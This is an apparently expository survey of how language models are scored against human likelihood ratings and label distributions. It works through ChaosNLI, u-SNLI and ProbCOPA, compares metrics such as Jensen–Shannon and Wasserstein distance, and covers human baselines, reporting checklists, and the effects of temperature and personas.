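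Smaller response scales also increased the error on such tasks. This counts somewhat against Dai and Wang's advice to replace the 0–100 scale with 0–20, although their goal was for stated confidence to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and the shorter scale did this slightly better for every model they tested. When the human ratings come from a 0–100 slider, a simpler reason to keep that scale is that the model and the people then use the same one.

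### Repeated answers

To get a distribution instead of a single number, Kamath and colleagues gave each model every item 30 times at the default temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. ProbCOPA has 210 items, so this took 6,300 calls per model. Lee and colleagues did the same with labels. If *n_j* of *n* answers are label *j*, the estimated probability of that label is *n_j*/*n*.

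The spread of these answers measures random variation in the model's output to a fixed prompt, whereas the spread of human ratings comes from differences between people. A model asked 30 times for its best estimate could sensibly give the same number every time, and it would then look far less human than one whose answers vary. A low score shows that repeated sampling does not reproduce the spread of human ratings, but the model might still be able to predict those ratings.

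To test that, the evaluator can ask the model for the whole distribution. Meister and colleagues compared three ways of getting a group's answers to multiple-choice survey questions from a model. They scored them by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the real ones:

| Source of the distribution | GPT-4's average error |
|---|---|
| The model states the percentages | 0.23 |
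| The model writes a sequence of 30 answers | 0.28 |
| Token probabilities of the options | 0.55 |
| Equal shares for every option, without a model | 0.36 |

The same model did much better or much worse than an even split, depending only on how the researchers obtained the distribution. Some of the error with 30 answers is unavoidable, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

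*BehaviorBench* (2026) also reports that most general-purpose models state the distribution of a population's answers more accurately than they simulate it. Models built to imitate human behaviour tended to do the reverse. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second on simulated distributions and last on stated ones.

Neither benchmark uses likelihood ratings of inferences. Lee and colleagues tested inference items, but with models from 2023 and labels instead of ratings. For one small model, Stable Vicuna, the Jensen–Shannon distance from the human labels was 0.33 when they used token probabilities and 0.50 when they sampled answers to the same type of prompt. If an evaluator uses token probabilities for open models and sampled answers for closed ones, differences in the scores may therefore come from the methods as much as from the models.

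### Bins with an expected value

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned language models to give finer answers than the numbers they would normally write. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into *N* equal bins and give each bin *b_j* its own token *t_j*.
2. Turn each human value *y* into a target distribution. Centre a narrow bell curve on *y*, and give each bin the share of the curve that lies over it.
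3. Fine-tune the model until its probabilities for the bin tokens match these targets.
4. For a new item *x*, multiply each bin's value *f*(*b_j*), such as its midpoint, by the probability of its token, and add up the results.

ŷ = Σ f(b_j) · p(t_j | x)

The bell curve lets the model learn differences smaller than a bin. With ten bins and a curve whose standard deviation is 0.05, both among the settings that Wang and colleagues tried, the targets for 0.72 and 0.78 are:

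| Human value | Bin 0.6–0.7 | Bin 0.7–0.8 | Bin 0.8–0.9 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 34% | 60% | 5% | 0.72 |
| 0.78 | 5% | 60% | 34% | 0.78 |

The remaining 1% lies further out. Without the curve, both values would have had the same target, 100% in the middle bin, so the model could not have learned to tell them apart.

Like any mean, the expected value does not show how the probability is spread. A model that puts half its probability in the lowest bin and half in the highest also gets 0.5. Wang and colleagues point out that training on the expected value alone would not prevent this, which is one reason they train on the whole set of bins.

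The model's spread over the bins needs its own test before it can be read as a prediction of human disagreement. Wang and colleagues use three of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's items to illustrate their claim that the model's distribution has several peaks where people disagree. But they did not train the model on the spread of human ratings. Their human data came from u-SNLI, which contains only averages, and the targets made from these always had a single narrow peak. They also trained on estimates from four other language models, and those targets could have several peaks when the models disagreed.

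Wang and colleagues also undid u-SNLI's logistic conversion before training, so those values are slider positions, not probabilities. This doesn't affect the rank correlations they report. To measure error in probability, an evaluator has to convert the predictions back.

### Scoring one number per item

Let *yᵢ* be the target for item *i*, such as the mean rating, and *ŷᵢ* the model's answer. Let ȳ and *m* be their respective averages over all *n* items.

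| Metric | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Items with the right label / *n* | How far a wrong answer was from the cut-off |
| Pearson correlation | Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(ŷᵢ − m) / √(Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² · Σ(ŷᵢ − m)²) | Whether the answers are all too high, too low or too close together |
| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks | Everything except the order |
| Mean squared error | Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / *n* | Whether the model distinguishes the items at all |

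Suppose people's mean ratings for four items are 10, 40, 60 and 90, and the correct label is "likely" for the items above 50. Four models might answer like this:

| Model's answers | Accuracy | Pearson | Spearman | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 49, 55, 64 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 420.5 |
| 10, 60, 40, 90 | 50% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 200 |
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 100% | 0.86 | 0.89 | 850 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50% | undefined | undefined | 850 |

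The model that squeezes its answers towards the middle has perfect correlations, although its answers are off by up to 30 points. The model that swaps the two middle items has the smallest squared error but only 50% accuracy. The model that answers only 0 or 100 has perfect accuracy, but its squared error is as large as that of answering 50 every time. Pearson and Spearman correlations also rank the model that swaps the middle items and the model that answers only 0 or 100 differently.

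Each metric measures something different, so an evaluator needs at least one for order and one for distance. On the u-SNLI development set, for example, Chen and colleagues' best model did better than their human group on squared error (0.069 against 0.076) but worse on Pearson correlation (0.68 against 0.70).

### Scoring a whole distribution

If *pᵢ* is the share of people who chose option *i* and *qᵢ* is the model's probability for it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

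KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It is 0 when the two distributions match. It has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an option that even one person chose. Swapping *p* and *q* can also change its value.

The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids these problems by comparing both distributions with their average, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

JSD(p, q) = √(½·KL(p‖m) + ½·KL(q‖m))

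Jensen–Shannon distance runs from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms but only to 0.83 with natural ones, so researchers should report which they use. KL divergence penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, as one of Nie and colleagues' results shows. On the part of ChaosNLI where annotators choose between two hypotheses, a BERT classifier and an even split both had a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.32, but the KL divergence was 3.80 for the classifier and 0.41 for the even split.

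KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon distance both ignore the order of the options. Suppose everyone rates an item 70, one model always answers 60, and another always answers 0. The answer of 60 is better because it is closer to the human rating. But if we treat each number as a separate option, both models get an infinite KL divergence and a Jensen–Shannon distance of 1, since neither ever gives the number that people gave.

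Wasserstein distance reflects this because it measures how far the ratings have to move. The two models score 10 and 70. In its general form, the distance is

W(P, Q) = inf E|X − Y|

where the infimum (the lowest achievable value) is over all ways of pairing ratings *X* from distribution *P* with ratings *Y* from *Q*. In practice there is no need to search through the pairings. With the same number of ratings on each side, sort both lists, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on up, and average the absolute differences. With unequal numbers, the distance is the area between the two cumulative curves.

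Kamath and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance over KL divergence because people and models may use different parts of the scale. The main limitation of Wasserstein distance is that a value of 10 may come from answers that are all 10 points too high or from answers that are too narrowly spread. Comparing it with the difference between the means helps to distinguish these cases, since the Wasserstein distance is always at least as large as that difference. The metric also treats the step from 0 to 1 the same as the step from 50 to 51, which u-SNLI's stretched slider was meant to avoid.

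Differential entropy describes the spread of one distribution and says nothing about where on the scale it lies:

h(X) = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx

Here *f* is the density of the ratings. If they are spread evenly over a range of width *w*, the entropy is log *w*. With natural logarithms, an even spread over 10 points has an entropy of 2.3. An even spread over 0–5 and 95–100 has the same entropy because it also covers 10 points in total. Its standard deviation, however, is 47.5 instead of 2.9. Kamath and colleagues preferred entropy to variance because entropy is low when ratings form two tight clusters, even if the clusters are far apart.

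An evaluator has to estimate *f* from a few dozen ratings, so the entropy estimate depends on how much she smooths. When all the ratings are identical, the entropy is minus infinity in theory and an arbitrary negative number in practice. Changing the rating scale from 0–100 to 0–1 also lowers every entropy value by 4.6.

### Ten raters and two models

Suppose ten people rate an item 30, 40, 50, 50, 60, 60, 70, 70, 80 and 90, for a mean of 60. Model A outputs 60 ten times. Model B outputs each of the human ratings plus 10, so its mean is 70.

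Both lists are already in order, so the Wasserstein distance is the average difference between paired values. Model A's answers differ from the ratings by 30, 20, 10, 10, 0, 0, 10, 10, 20 and 30 points, an average of 14. Model B's answers each differ by 10 points, so its average is 10.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "likely" (mean above 50) | Right | Right | Tie |
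| Error of the mean | 0 | 10 | A |
| Wasserstein distance | 14 | 10 | B |
| Standard deviation (people: 17.3) | 0 | 17.3 | B |
| Jensen–Shannon distance, each number as an option | 0.78 | 0.35 | B |

Model A is the better choice for estimating how likely the hypothesis is, and model B for predicting the range of opinions. B's advantage on Wasserstein distance depends on the size of its error. If B had been 15 points too low on every rating, its distance would have been 15, slightly worse than A's 14.

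Now suppose model B adds only 5 to each rating. Its Wasserstein distance falls from 10 to 5, but its Jensen–Shannon distance rises from 0.35 to 1, the worst possible score. This happens because 35, 45 and 55 never match the multiples of ten that people gave. Grouping the numbers into wider bins would reduce this effect, but the score would then depend on where the bins begin. Wasserstein distance is the safer measure for ratings on an ordered scale. Jensen–Shannon distance is better suited to entailment, neutral and contradiction, because these labels have no specified distances between them.

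### Building a human baseline

An evaluator can build a human baseline as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items that covers the whole range of likelihoods.
2. Recruit people who took no part in the original rating, from the same population, and give them the same instructions, practice items and attention checks.
3. Collect as many ratings per item as the model gives answers.
4. Score the group and the model against the original ratings, on the same items and with the same metric.
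5. Resample the items many times to see how much the gap between the group and the model could vary by chance.

The number of ratings affects Wasserstein distance as it does correlations. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, two groups of 30 ratings from the same population will be about 7 points apart on average. A model that matched the population perfectly but gave only 10 answers would be about 9 points from the original 30 ratings, and would look worse than people only because it gave fewer answers.

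Splitting the original ratings in half costs less than recruiting a new group, but it makes people look less consistent than they are. With 28 ratings, each half has only 14, and the expected distance between the halves is almost 10 points. Splitting also can't show whether a new round of recruitment would produce different ratings.

Nie and colleagues followed the stricter procedure for ChaosNLI. They drew 200 items from each of its three parts and collected 100 new labels per item from an entirely new set of annotators. The Jensen–Shannon distances between the old and new labels were between 0.04 and 0.07. Chen and colleagues' baseline for u-SNLI is weaker because they used the same annotators as before, on pairs they had not yet seen. Any habits those annotators shared would make human agreement look higher than it would be with new people.

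Nie and colleagues' figures describe the performance of a crowd. A single person picks only one label, which approximates a distribution poorly. If people's labels split 60%, 30% and 10%, putting all the weight on the most common label gives a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.49 from the full distribution (with base-2 logarithms). A model could easily do better than that and still perform much worse than a crowd.

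The people in the baseline should also answer the same question as the model, so if the model has to predict how a population would respond, they should predict that too. Meister and colleagues did this for two of their datasets, where four crowdworkers estimated the distribution of answers to each question.

### What to report

- The model's exact version, the date, the temperature and the reasoning setting.
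- The full prompt, including the scale and any verbal guide, and whether it asks for one number, several or a distribution.
- The number of answers per item and how the evaluator combined them.
- How many answers contained no usable number, and whether the evaluator asked again or dropped the item.
- How often the model gave each of its most common values.
- The target, and how many people rated each item.
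- At least one metric for order and one for distance, plus one for the whole distribution if the target is a distribution, with the units and the base of any logarithm.
- The score of a constant answer or an even split on the same items.
- How many people the human baseline combines, how the evaluator recruited them and which items they rated.
- Every individual rating and model answer, so that others can apply a different metric.

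## How model rankings change when the target is no longer one label

Around 2020, Nie and colleagues scored models against the label distributions in ChaosNLI, and Chen and colleagues scored them against the average ratings in u-SNLI. Those models are now outdated, but researchers have since scored newer ones on the same items, so we can see which findings still hold.

### A hundred labels instead of five

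For the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues relabelled 3,113 development items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. For the third part, they relabelled all 1,532 development items from αNLI, whether or not people agreed on them. In αNLI, people read the beginning and end of a short story and choose which of two events better explains how the beginning led to the end.

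In one SNLI item, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items, but only 11% of the αNLI items.

Nie and colleagues then scored nine models, all fine-tuned on data with a single correct label per item. These are some of the results for the MNLI part:

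| | Accuracy, old labels | Accuracy, new majority labels | Jensen–Shannon distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 67.4% | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.87 |
| BART | 66.4% | 59.2% | 0.317 | 0.88 |
| BERT-base | 59.9% | 55.9% | 0.306 | 0.72 |
| DistilBERT | 54.7% | 51.0% | 0.313 | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every label | – | – | 0.302 | 0.36 |
| A new crowd of 100 people | 66% | 86% | 0.070 | 0.04 |

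RoBERTa-large scores about as well as the new crowd on the old labels, but 22 points below it on the new majority labels. On 200 randomly chosen items, the crowd's majority choice matched the old label 66% of the time, slightly less often than the model did. That 66% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so either could be modestly ahead on the old labels, but a 22-point gap is much too large to be chance. The scores are close on the old labels because most people now disagree with a third of them, so a crowd that answers as most people do can't score much above two-thirds.

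All nine models were further from the label distribution than a uniform guess was, including those that usually picked the right label. Overconfidence can produce this result. Suppose people's labels split 60%, 30% and 10%. A model that puts 98% on the most popular label and 1% on each of the others has a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.36 from that split (with natural logarithms), compared with 0.23 for a uniform guess. If the model puts its 98% on the second most popular label instead, the distance rises to 0.55.

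The published scores can also show how far two measures agree on the order of the nine models. These are the rank correlations:

| Rankings compared | SNLI part | MNLI part | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on old labels and accuracy on new majority labels | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy on new majority labels and Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.73 | −0.10 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy on new majority labels and KL divergence | −0.22 | −0.77 | 0.00 |

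Correcting the labels hardly changed the models' ranking, even where a third of the labels changed. Scoring against the whole label distribution could change the ranking greatly, depending on the items and the metric. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had the lowest accuracy of the nine models on both the SNLI and MNLI parts but the best KL divergence on both, probably because its predictions were less confident and KL divergence penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

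Nine models are too few for precise conclusions, because a rank correlation has to be beyond about ±0.7 before chance is an unlikely explanation. On the MNLI part, all nine Jensen–Shannon distances also lie within 0.011 of each other, so the rank correlation of −0.10 shows that this measure barely separates the models, not that it reverses their order.

When Nie and colleagues sorted the items by how much people agreed, model accuracy fell from about 0.9 on the items with the most agreement to about 0.5 on those with the least. Some of that fall is unavoidable. If people split 40%, 35% and 25% across three labels, the majority label leads by only five percentage points, and another 100 people might well favor a different one.

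### A slider cut into three labels

A year earlier, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had made a similar comparison with about 100 pairs from each of their five datasets. They fine-tuned BERT on each dataset, leaving those pairs out, and scored it against both the original labels and new ones. For datasets with three labels, they made the new labels by dividing the rating slider into three equal parts and taking the part that most raters chose.

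| Dataset | BERT's accuracy, original labels | BERT's accuracy, new labels | New labels that match the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89% | 83% | 79% |
| MNLI | 82% | 69% | 71% |
| RTE-2 | 46% | 47% | 69% |
| DNC | 90% | 80% | 78% |
| JOCI | 70% | 58% | 65% |

The MNLI percentages correspond to 81 correct answers out of 99 under the original labels and 68 under the new ones. BERT matched both labels on 62 pairs, only the original label on 19, and only the new label on 6. The 95% range for the 13-point drop is therefore roughly 4 to 23 points. The 6-point drop on SNLI could easily be chance, because BERT matched only the original label on 13 pairs and only the new label on 7.

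More raters can't explain all of the label changes. In ChaosNLI, the changed labels amount to about 5% of the whole MNLI development set, but in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's sample, which was not selected for disagreement, 29% of the labels changed. One reason is that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski drew their pairs from the training sets, where the original label often comes from one person. Another is that everything above 67 on a scale from 0 to 100 became entailment, so a hypothesis that people thought likely but not certain would count as entailed when the usual label is neutral. The test therefore combines the effect of asking more people with the effects of a new question and an arbitrary threshold.

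On pairs where all three labels coincided, so that BERT at least had the right answer, its probabilities still differed from people's judgments. The cross-entropy between the two, a measure of mismatch, was 0.37. It would have been about 0.03 if the judgments had been random draws from BERT's probabilities. BERT's confidence depended largely on the dataset. It usually put nearly all its probability on one label in SNLI and almost always spread it over several in RTE-2.

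### A graded scale with two or three raters

u-SNLI allows a different test, of how much a model can learn about graded judgments from labels alone. Chen and colleagues trained BERT in several ways and compared its predictions with the average ratings in the test set:

| Training data | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55,517 graded pairs with the premises removed | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.106 |
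| About 500,000 SNLI labels, converted to three numbers | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.093 |
| 55,517 graded pairs | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.078 |
| Both the labels and the graded pairs | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.073 |

Training on the graded pairs worked better than training on nine times as many labeled pairs. After training on labels alone, the model's predictions clustered around the three numbers it had learned, so it could barely rank the hypotheses within a category. It was not much better than the model given only the hypotheses, which still reached 0.41 because some hypotheses are likely or unlikely whatever the premise, and because SNLI's writers tended to word entailed and contradicted hypotheses differently.

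Part of the advantage of graded training may come from exposing the model to how these raters used the slider, which training on labels did not do. But the stretching of the slider can't explain the gap in Spearman correlation, because that measure depends only on the order of the items.

More recent models can also order hypotheses within a single category, an ability that SNLI's labels cannot measure. Wang and colleagues (2025), who developed the method with bins and expected values, asked two reasoning models to estimate likelihoods for only the neutral u-SNLI items. Their estimates had Spearman correlations of 0.69 and 0.74 with the average human ratings. When the models compared pairs of items instead of giving numbers, the correlations were slightly lower, at 0.64 and 0.70.

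On u-SNLI as a whole, Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned models reached Spearman correlations of 0.80 to 0.81, compared with the 0.727 that Chen and colleagues had reported for people. Averages of two or three ratings are noisy, and this noise lowers the human score more than a model's, so the higher correlations do not mean the models are better than people at judging likelihood. A model that repeated the crowd's true means would reach about 0.86.

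The fine-tuned models had trained on tens of thousands of ratings from the annotators whose answers served as the target. The comparison with people therefore shows that a model can learn to predict the group's average rating more accurately than three more ratings from the same group can. Showing that the models have better judgment than people would require a target that does not come from the raters, such as known frequencies.

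Training on the target can matter more than general ability. Ranking the following models by u-SNLI alone would mostly show which ones had trained on it. An older RoBERTa model fine-tuned on u-SNLI scored 0.71, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which Wang and colleagues prompted without examples, scored 0.63 and 0.70. On Circa, where people judged whether an indirect answer to a question means yes, the two prompted models did better than the models fine-tuned only on u-SNLI. The prompted models scored 0.66 and 0.73, compared with 0.43 for RoBERTa and 0.54 for the best of the fine-tuned models.

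Scores were higher against a less noisy target. When Wang and colleagues compared their model's answers with likelihoods derived from ChaosNLI's 100 labels per item, the correlation was 0.90 on the SNLI part and 0.80 on the MNLI part. The items differ from those in u-SNLI, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but 0.90 is above the ceiling for three-rater targets, which suggests that noisy ratings lowered the u-SNLI scores.

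### Language models on ChaosNLI

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, scored six base models on ChaosNLI. These models had learned to predict text but had no further training to follow instructions. Each saw the answer options as letters, and its probabilities for the letters served as its label distribution. On the MNLI part, correcting the labels changed the accuracies like this:

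| Model | Old labels | New majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0% | 51.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 51.0% |

Two neighbouring pairs swapped places in the ranking, Llama 70B with Mixtral 8x22B and Mistral 7B with Mixtral 8x7B. Llama 70B now leads Mixtral 8x22B by about eight items out of 1,599, so the order of those two is uncertain. The order didn't change on the SNLI part or on αNLI. As with the older models, better majority labels changed the scores much more than the ranking.

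One item shows how old labels can cause a good answer to be marked wrong. The premise is that the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign best. Llama 405B chose entailment, as did 66 of 100 people, but the MNLI label is neutral. An answer can also be marked right by accident. On another item, 48 people chose entailment and 40 chose contradiction, and the model's answer of contradiction counted as correct because it matched the old label.

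The results for label distributions differed more from those of 2020. All six models were closer to the human distributions than a uniform guess was, even on the MNLI part, and the larger models were closer than the smaller ones. In 2020, larger models had been no closer on the MNLI part. One likely reason for the change is that the older models had been fine-tuned on single labels, which rewards putting all the probability on one answer. The new models were still much further from the human distributions than two crowds are from each other. Madaan and colleagues also trained two models from scratch and found that their distance from the human distributions fell steadily during training.

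Reasoning can move accuracy and closeness to people in opposite directions. In January 2026, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the answer probabilities of seven open models before and after they had written out their reasoning. On the MNLI part, reasoning lowered accuracy for five of the seven but brought six closer to the human label distribution. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, fell from 73% to 67% accuracy while its Jensen–Shannon divergence improved from 0.080 to 0.072. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that reasoning had made this model worse. (The divergence is usually the square of the distance, so these values should not be compared with those from 2020.)

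When the models reasoned before answering, the two measures agreed fairly well on the order of the seven models on the MNLI part, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but not at all on the SNLI part, where it was 0.02. The SNLI accuracies were all between 75% and 78%, so accuracy barely separated the models there. RoBERTa-large had scored 79% against the new majority labels in 2020. All seven models were open and had at most 70 billion parameters, so these results do not show how well the leading closed models would do.

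Chen, Hull and colleagues then gave each model the reasoning written by every other model. On the MNLI part, the choice of reasoning text accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy, while the model that read it accounted for 83% of the variation in divergence from people. They argue that reasoning usually ends with an explicit conclusion, which any model can follow, but gives little guidance on how to divide the remaining probability among the other labels, so models fall back on their own tendencies. Accuracy and divergence can therefore rank systems differently because they partly measure different things, in this case the conclusion of a text and the tendencies of the model reading it.

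Accuracy rankings can also mislead someone choosing a panel of models. To improve their small panels, Li and colleagues removed models ranked in the top six of 32 for accuracy and added models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels' votes were closer to the human label distribution in all eight combinations of panel size and dataset. Three of the datasets were the parts of ChaosNLI.

### The same hypotheses with text and with images

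SNLI's premises began as image captions, so researchers can replace the text with the original image. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 225 pairs originally labeled neutral. The same five people judged both versions of each pair, always starting with the text. Images did not clearly reduce disagreement. It fell for 63 pairs and rose for 85, and the majority label changed for about half of them.

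In one pair, the premise mentions a man, a gun and a dog, and the hypothesis is that a hunter is posing with his dog. All five people chose neutral for the text, but for the image, two chose neutral, two chose contradiction and one chose entailment. Those who chose contradiction could see that the man was shooting rather than posing, while the person who chose entailment focused on the hunting.

Riedler and colleagues scored 13 vision-language models on both versions. With text, accuracy and Jensen–Shannon distance from the human labels put the models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97), and a model with the joint highest accuracy, InternVL3.5-4B, was also the closest to people. With images, the rank correlation was only about 0.6:

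| Model | Accuracy, images | Jensen–Shannon distance, images |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | 61.8% (1st) | 0.446 (6th) |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 60.4% (2nd) | 0.454 (8th) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.5% (4th) | 0.426 (1st) |

The differences at the top are small. Molmo2-8B labelled only about seven more images correctly than InternVL3.5-8B, and five labels per item give a rough estimate of the human distribution. Most of the text versions kept "neutral" as their majority label, so a model that always answered "neutral" could have scored up to 86% on them. Accuracy with text may therefore reflect a model's tendency to answer "neutral" as much as its ability to read.

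### Do contested items exaggerate the effect?

A benchmark of items that divided the original annotators, like the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI, will make majority labels look less reliable than they usually are. The majority labels that changed on reannotation make up only 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of MNLI's. RoBERTa-large had about 62 fewer correct answers on the MNLI part under the new labels. If no other labels changed, that would lower its accuracy on the full set of about 10,000 items by only 0.6 points.

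Choosing contested items also picks up some whose votes were flukes. If 93% of people would call the headphones item neutral, the chance that exactly three of five annotators choose entailment is about 3 in 1,000. A development set of 10,000 items can still contain a number of such flukes, and keeping only items with a three-to-two vote concentrates them.

The rankings also support the objection. On αNLI, which Nie and colleagues relabelled in full, ranking models by Jensen–Shannon distance gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Riedler and colleagues found the same with text, where people agreed unanimously on nearly half the pairs. When most items have a clear answer, a model that often gives the wrong one will also be far from the label distribution. However, αNLI has only two options, which ties the two measures more closely than three would. Even on αNLI, the order by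 KL divergence was unrelated to the order by accuracy.

The objection is weaker when the models being compared are strong, because strong models make many of their mistakes on contested items. By the old labels, RoBERTa-large got about 521 items wrong on the MNLI part, which equals 5 points of accuracy on the full set. That would be half the errors of a model that scores 90% overall. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI items that Llama 405B got wrong and found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in every one. If other top models make similar errors, the ranking of the best models on the full benchmark depends heavily on items for which one label is a poor target.

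Annotators also disagree somewhat on the other items. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, roughly what a 95% to 5% split would give, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, which is about what a 76% to 24% split would give. They did not relabel the items on which four of five annotators had agreed, and some of those labels would probably change too, so 3.8% and 5.1% are minimum figures.

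An evaluator could determine how large the effect is on an ordinary benchmark by comparing the rankings on randomly chosen items instead of items selected for annotator disagreement. At ChaosNLI's rate of pay, 100 labels for each of 500 random MNLI items would cost about $2,500.

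## How reasoning models compare with many-rater likelihood judgments

ProbCOPA has about 28 human ratings per item, so it can show whether a model's ratings agree with people's and whether they vary in the same way. In February 2026, Kamath and colleagues reported results for eight reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Each model rated all 210 items 30 times, for about 50,000 ratings in total.

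The prompt included the verbal guide but not the practice items with feedback or the advice to consider other possible effects. The models therefore had less help than people in learning to use the middle of the scale, where the results differ most.

### Close at the ends, apart in the middle

On items that people found very likely or very unlikely, the models' medians were close to people's. On items with human medians near the middle of the scale, the models' medians no longer tracked people's. Unstable human ratings can't explain this, because the medians from a new group of 30 people closely matched the original ones across the whole scale.

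The models also rarely gave middling ratings to any item. Across the dataset, their ratings lack the middle peak that people's have.

COPA's original question, which of two alternatives is more plausible, would not reveal any of this. Suppose people's median ratings for the two alternatives are 80 and 45, and two models answer like this:

| | First alternative (people: 80) | Second alternative (people: 45) | COPA choice | Average error |
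|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78 | 47 | Right | 2 |
| Model B | 98 | 5 | Right | 29 |

Both models get full marks on COPA, as would a model that rated every correct alternative 100 and every incorrect one 0. An evaluator can calculate a COPA score from ProbCOPA ratings by checking which alternative a model rated higher in each of the 105 pairs, but can't recover the ratings from a COPA score.

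COPA dates from 2011, and Kamath and colleagues think most of the models probably saw it in training. They doubt this matters much, since the likelihood question is new, but accept that it could affect the ratings. A model that had learned the answer key might rate the correct alternative too high and the other too low, leaving few ratings in the middle, which is the pattern they found. Researchers could test this with newly written items, or by checking whether the models' ratings of the existing items tend to err in the direction of the answer key.

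### Less variation than people

On every item, Gemini 3's 30 answers varied less than people's ratings, as measured by differential entropy, and the other models' answers almost always did too. All eight models' answers were further from the original human ratings in Wasserstein distance than the new group's ratings were. The distances were largest on items whose median human rating was near the middle of the scale. Kamath and colleagues plot each model's distances instead of listing them, and the *ProbCOPA Interactive Explorer* shows them for each item.

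Pooling the answers of all eight models brought the distribution closer to people's, but the new group was closer, even though the pool had the advantage of about 240 answers per item. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a perfect pool of that size would be about 5 points from the original ratings, compared with 7 for a perfect group of 30. The actual pool's larger distance from people's ratings fits Li and colleagues' finding that models share many of their mistakes.

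Pooling models' ratings may work better for matching people's average ratings than for matching the distribution of their ratings. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compares people's and models' ratings of how likely a member of a category is to have a certain feature. Single models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.38 to 0.85, while ratings averaged over groups of models correlated at 0.79 to 0.87.

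Kamath and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 items but left it out of their main results. It typically gave an item the same number in all 30 runs. At low and medium reasoning effort, every response was exactly 10 tokens long and had no reasoning summary. At high effort, about a fifth of responses had one, but the answers still hardly varied. The researchers suspect that the model, or the system serving it, classified the items as too easy to need reasoning, but they could not check. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of reasoning models, and including it would have made the lack of variation look even more extreme.

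### Temperature, personas and reasoning effort

Kamath and colleagues used the same 30 items to test three ways of changing the models' answers. The first, raising the temperature, made the answers more varied and, for some models, closer to people's. But before the variation reached human levels, many responses turned into endless random text without a rating.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show why temperature is such a weak tool. Before choosing a token, a model gives each option a raw score. If the top two scores differ by *g*, then at temperature *T* the odds between those options are

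odds = e^(g/T)

For some simple tasks, they measured a gap of more than 14 in GPT-4o. A gap of 14 gives odds of about 1.2 million to 1 at a temperature of 1, and 1,100 to 1 at a temperature of 2, the highest setting available. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17. In a reasoning model, the temperature also applies to every word of the reasoning, which may become incoherent long before the final number starts to vary.

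The second approach gave the model a different persona for each of its 30 answers. Some personas were demographic, such as a 58-year-old factory worker in Detroit nearing retirement, and others described a personality. Both kinds sometimes added variation, but far too little. One likely reason is that the personas have little to do with the items. Knowing that someone works in a factory hardly helps predict how likely they think it is that someone with a flat bike tire will pump it up.

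Even on questions where background matters, personas don't reproduce the differences between people who share a background. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real respondents to a European survey and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with those respondents' own. The models gave something close to the typical answer for each profile. Differences between personas produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as the same characteristics explained in people's answers. But when GPT-5-mini answered repeatedly as the same persona, its answers had only 12% of the variation that people's characteristics left unexplained.

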